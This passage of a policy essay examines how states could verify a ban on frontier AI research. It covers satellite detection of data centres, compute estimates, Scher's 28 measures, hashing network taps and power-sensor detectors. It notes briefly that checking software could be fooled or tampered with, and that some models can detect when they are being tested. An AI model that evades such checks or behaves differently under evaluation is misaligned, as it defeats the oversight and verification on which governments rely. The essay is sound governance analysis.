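In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how small a data centre can be before the usual methods fail to detect it. Satellite images can usually reveal a site that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, because its cooling equipment is large. Smaller sites look much like ordinary commercial buildings and are much harder to detect. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open-source study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government deliberately hiding a site could conceal 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

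Sales records help narrow the search. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. New chips are easier to follow because few factories make them. The search for hidden chips would therefore be hardest at the start of an agreement. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which assesses ways for regulators to confirm where a chip is, reports that smugglers already move AI chips on a large scale.

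### How many chips an experiment needs

A covert project is a threat only if it can make progress with the chips it can hide. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much computing went into developing 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 from Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it and calculated the capacity of the chips used.

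About half the innovations needed less capacity than eight H100s. A limit of roughly 10²¹ operations on each set of experiments would also have allowed about half of them. The inventors of the Transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations and eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100. Sixteen H100s could repeat all their experiments in about two hours. Under MIRI's draft agreement, a cluster of that size would not have to be at a monitored site, and none of those training runs would need approval.

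These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so they understate what the research used. But researchers with fewer chips could have run those chips for longer or chosen their experiments more carefully. The study also covers only published methods for the main phase of training, and developers now make many of their gains in later phases.

The capacity of the hardware used for these innovations roughly doubled each year, and Barnett calculates that a typical innovation would need about 1,000 H100s by 2028 if the trend continued. Inspectors could find 1,000 chips more easily than eight, but that is still well below the size that satellites reliably detect.

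*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, is more encouraging for inspectors. The researchers changed one component at a time in small language models and measured how much training compute each improvement saved. Most of the improvements less than doubled efficiency, and together they gave less than a tenfold gain. Two other changes, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, became more valuable as training runs grew.

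For a large training run of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the improvements they could account for since 2012 had made training 3,360 times as efficient. The two scale-dependent changes contributed a factor of about 1,300. Because such gains multiply, the natural way to compare them is by their logarithms:

$$\frac{\ln 1{,}300}{\ln 3{,}360} \approx 0.88$$

By this measure, 88% of the progress came from changes that work best at large scale. The figure depends on extrapolation from small experiments, and it would change if someone found a better way to train the design that the Transformer replaced. When the researchers varied the key difference between the two designs by 25% in either direction, the two changes still accounted for most of the measured progress.

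Barnett's finding favours evaders, because a search for new methods can fit on a cluster too small to detect. But a small test may not reveal how valuable a method is, and exploiting it fully takes a large cluster, so Gundlach's finding favours inspectors. The Transformer shows that the two findings are compatible. Its inventors needed very little hardware, but developers got most of the benefit later, in huge training runs. Inspectors would therefore be more likely to stop people from exploiting a discovery than from making it.

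### Scher's 28 mechanisms

Scher lists 28 measures that could give governments confidence in a research ban. He considers three kinds of violator: a secret government project, an established company that generally obeys the law, and academics or others with few resources. Within each group of measures, the table keeps Scher's order, which reflects an informal judgement of costs and benefits.

| Group | Measures, most promising first |
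|---|---|
| Finding covert projects (8) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known suspects; intelligence to identify unknown ones; interviews; international search warrants; leaders' public insistence on compliance; lie detection; sting operations |
| Watching declared organisations (12) | Code review by AI; resident auditors; software that monitors employees; checks on chip design tools; checks on chip factories; signed statements from several employees; advance registration of research plans; review before publication; education; records open to inspectors; tests for unexplained gains in ability; secure workplaces |
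| Checking declared chips (5) | Reviewing training runs for new methods; monitoring what users ask models to do; reviewing training data; looking for forbidden experiments; allowing only approved models |
| Limiting the spread of know-how (3) | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research; preventing its spread; protecting existing methods and data |

Whistleblower programmes come first because governments could set them up quickly and they would intrude on few people. Scher suggests anonymous channels, rewards, and asylum for informants and their families. He models this on the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Many people could report a large project, but a small, loyal team might keep its secret. Even Biopreparat, which employed thousands, operated for more than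 15 years before a senior defector exposed it.

Intelligence agencies could look for the same projects from outside by intercepting messages, recruiting sources, and watching for unusual hiring, payments or chip rentals. They could also read what researchers publish, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does in its nuclear work. These methods are ready now, but AI research leaves less physical evidence than a nuclear programme.

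A tip from either source would be more useful if inspectors could follow it up. Scher suggests search warrants approved by an international judge whom the host country has accepted. He models the right to search at short notice on the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections, which no state has ever requested.

For declared organisations, Scher puts automated code review first. An AI system would read a laboratory's code, experiment logs and research documents, and tell inspectors only about possible violations. It could catch forbidden experiments recorded in those files, including any started by mistake, but it would miss work that was never recorded there. Companies already use AI to find bugs, but inspectors would also need a usable definition of restricted research, and they would have to make sure that every relevant file was reviewed and that nobody had fooled or tampered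 with the system.

Inspectors could use similar software to check users' requests, the models' answers and any tools the models used for signs of restricted research. This could catch someone who used a capable model to plan experiments or write the code for them. It would miss requests that the software misclassified and anything run on hidden chips. AI companies already screen requests for other kinds of misuse, and Scher thinks adding AI research would be fairly easy. Proving to a rival government that the screening covers every request would be much harder.

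Checking large training runs at declared sites may be the most valuable measure against a covert project. Inspectors would review the code before a run, as under MIRI's draft, for unknown methods that might advance frontier AI. Suppose a secret team found a better training method on a few dozen chips and wanted to use it at full scale. If the agreement covered all the largest clusters, the team would have to submit the method to inspectors or settle for much smaller runs. Gundlach's findings suggest that the team could lose much of the method's benefit in smaller runs. The check can't detect the original research, and it would fail if the team had a large hidden data centre. It also needs a trustworthy way to confirm that the reviewed code is the code that ran, and nobody has yet built one for use between rival states.

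Inspectors can also test finished models for signs of a violation. If an agreement has frozen both compute and methods, a sudden improvement suggests that somebody has broken it. Scher treats an unexplained improvement as a reason to investigate, which is sensible because a company might have found a better way to use an old model. However, inspectors can test only the models they know about, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

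### Proving what declared chips have done

A company could prove its compliance by giving inspectors all its code, data and model weights, but the inspectors could then steal its most valuable secrets. Coe and Vaynman described the same trade-off in arms inspections. Computer scientists hope to ease it by having a machine check this material and report only the result.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a system that would work roughly like this:

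1. A device on the network cables, called a tap, turns the data that passes into short codes called hashes. Inspectors can't work out the data from a hash, but changing the data would change the hash.
2. The inspectors keep the hashes. The owner keeps the data and declares which jobs produced it.
3. Later the inspectors choose some of the hashes and ask for the matching data.
4. The owner sends the data to a neutral data centre that both governments helped to build and secure. Computers there confirm that it matches the hashes and test whether the job obeyed the rules, for example by running it again.
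5. The inspectors learn the result but never see the data.

The hashes stop the owner from inventing a lawful explanation afterwards. Inspectors also don't have to check every record. If a share $p$ of the records is false and they check $k$ at random, the chance that they find at least one false record is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Checking 3,200 records at random gives a 96% chance of catching an owner who has falsified one record in a thousand, however many records there are. If the owner has falsified only one in a million, the chance is about 0.3%. Random checks therefore suit a rule about large training runs much better than a ban on small experiments.

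In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) present a design for such a tap on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. Neither side would have to trust a chip made by the other. Optical splitters would let the owner see everything the inspectors receive, and so confirm that only hashes leave the building. The researchers estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The tap would not stop forbidden work inside the data centre, but it would make the results much harder to get out unnoticed.

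Cryptographers are also working on zero-knowledge proofs, which might remove the need to send data to a neutral site. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains how the owner turns a computation into a long list of equations and proves that it knows values satisfying all of them, without revealing the values. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a MIRI working paper, looks for methods that engineers could quickly add to existing data centres. It favours taps and isolated checking facilities for now, with zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative once they mature.

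Sensors outside the chips could provide a separate check. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, put a current sensor on the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded about 23 hours of activity. A program learned the electrical pattern of permitted activity (running a model or sitting idle) and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second recordings of forbidden training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. In a test of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among permitted activity, typically within about three seconds.

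This improves on earlier detectors, which learned from examples of training and were 97–98% accurate overall but did worse against some disguises they had not seen before. But Kimpson's trial used only one chip and a small model, and did not test the detector against an opponent who adapted to it. The method also depends on a complete and honest recording of the permitted work. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at that rate 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour.

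Measuring how much work a chip has done is harder than recognising what kind of work it was. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden computing, but that the limit became much tighter when inspectors could also rerun the declared work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that a power meter covering a whole data centre could detect training hidden among ordinary use of a model.

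Even a perfect detector of training would not be enough to enforce a research ban, because some training is lawful. A hospital's permitted training run and a forbidden test of a new method may produce the same power readings, so a person or a program has to examine the code to tell them apart. Sensors such as power meters are most useful for showing that no undeclared training took place, so that inspectors can concentrate on the training the owner declared.

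Chip makers could instead build the checks into the chips, some of which already have security features that could help. But a government would have to trust its rival's suppliers, and every known way to examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip destroys it. Baker and colleagues therefore want several independent layers of checks. Three rely on technology (features inside the chips, network taps and sensors) and three on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence).

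According to Baker and colleagues, engineers still have much to develop, including network taps and sensors that both sides have vetted, tamper-proof enclosures for servers, secure computers for the checks, and ways to recognise code and data designed to deceive the checks. Until engineers make substantial progress on these problems, Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers.

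Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. Work on some of the components has now moved from theory to hardware. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with repeated computations on a rack of H200s. A successful pilot would show that the components work together, though a rack is much smaller and simpler than a data centre with 100,000 chips.

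Officials would also have to decide what to do when a check fails. A mismatched hash could mean cheating, a hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software. The online version of the MIRI paper warns that an agreement would soon collapse if governments treated every fault as a violation, but that ignoring faults would let a cheater pass off violations as faults. It proposes running the system before the agreement takes effect, for long enough to learn which errors are normal.

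### When AI does the research

As long as people do most of the research, inspectors have a fairly small group to watch. Scher cites a range from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting all software engineers and everyone at AI chip companies. He considers tens of thousands reasonable. In a 2025 interview, David Luan, who headed an Amazon AI laboratory, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to build a frontier model with a huge computing budget.

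A small workforce makes interviews and whistleblower programmes practical. It also makes a ban easier to enforce, because people with rare skills have other career options and would not want to risk prison. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Those who continued would probably include the most determined researchers and any who worked for a government.

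Automation would weaken these advantages. OpenAI's agents already complete almost half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they receive, according to its November 2026 figures. If AI systems eventually do nearly all the work, a covert project might need only hidden chips, a copied model and a few people to run them. Intelligence agencies would then have little hiring to notice, and hardly anyone could become a whistleblower.

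Scher's fourth group of measures is meant to prevent this. Governments could limit computer code to, for example, 5% of a model's training data, require the finished model to score poorly on tests of AI research, and make companies protect the weights of capable models. But companies have already trained models that can do part of the research, and Scher doubts that companies could stop a well-resourced state from stealing the weights. These measures would work best if governments adopted them before fully capable models existed, because nobody can reliably recall a stolen copy.

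Chips would still limit an automated project. Its AI researchers would need chips to think and more chips to test their ideas, and experts disagree about how severely this would slow them down. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates an extreme case in which an AI system's capability $C$ depends on the quality of its algorithms $A$ and its training compute $T$:

$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T$$

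If $A$ and $T$ both equal 10, capability is 100. Raising $A$ to 1,000 changes nothing until the project gets more compute. In such a world, a secret team of brilliant AI researchers with few chips would produce mostly designs it could not use.

The same paper cautions that researchers may have found methods that favour large training runs because they expected to have more compute every year. A covert project with a fixed number of chips would look for methods that suit small runs, and nobody knows how many of those exist. Gundlach's result is therefore better evidence of how AI has progressed than of what a determined team could do under a ban.

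Automating research would help inspectors in one respect, because reading everything an AI system writes raises fewer legal and moral objections than reading everything a person writes. If most research ran on declared chips, software could monitor it in more detail than any auditor could monitor a human laboratory. Inspectors would lose this advantage if the research ran on hidden chips, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest part of the problem.

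### The surveillance objection

Many of the 28 measures would intrude on people who have done nothing wrong. Researchers might have to accept monitoring software on their computers, official interviews, lie detector tests and a review of their work before publication. The earlier version of MIRI's draft suggests tracking the employment and whereabouts of people who used to do restricted research. Monitoring what users ask models to do would affect far more people, including patients, lawyers and journalists with no connection to AI research.

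Inaccurate tests would make this worse. Suppose officials gave lie detector tests to 20,000 researchers, of whom 100 had broken the rules, and the test was right 90% of the time. It would flag 90 violators and 1,990 innocent people. Scientists have not established that real lie detectors are reliable for screening. Scher ranks them near the bottom of his first group and would use them only to prompt further questions, but even being questioned could damage a career. Scher also warns that an authoritarian government could use these powers for political repression.

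Defenders of verification propose several safeguards. Software could do the first review and pass only suspicious cases to people. An official from a researcher's own country could oversee interviews, and an international judge could approve searches. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to agree before anyone used the monitoring equipment to shut down a data centre. They would also keep whistleblower reports private and limit them to possible violations.

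These rules would reduce the harm caused when honest officials make mistakes. They would do less against a government that controls its courts and inspectors, because the people under surveillance might have nobody independent to complain to. Automated review has a similar weakness, since whoever controls the software can change what it looks for. Letting other governments inspect the software would help if they care how it affects another country's citizens.

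Baker and colleagues' strongest privacy safeguard is to restrict the technical checks to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, which would exclude nearly all private citizens and universities. But about half of the innovations Barnett studied needed less capacity than eight H100s, so this limit would also exempt many of the experiments that a research ban is meant to stop. Governments could keep the limit and check only whether new methods appear in large training runs. To search for small experiments as well, they would have to monitor university clusters and eventually home computers.
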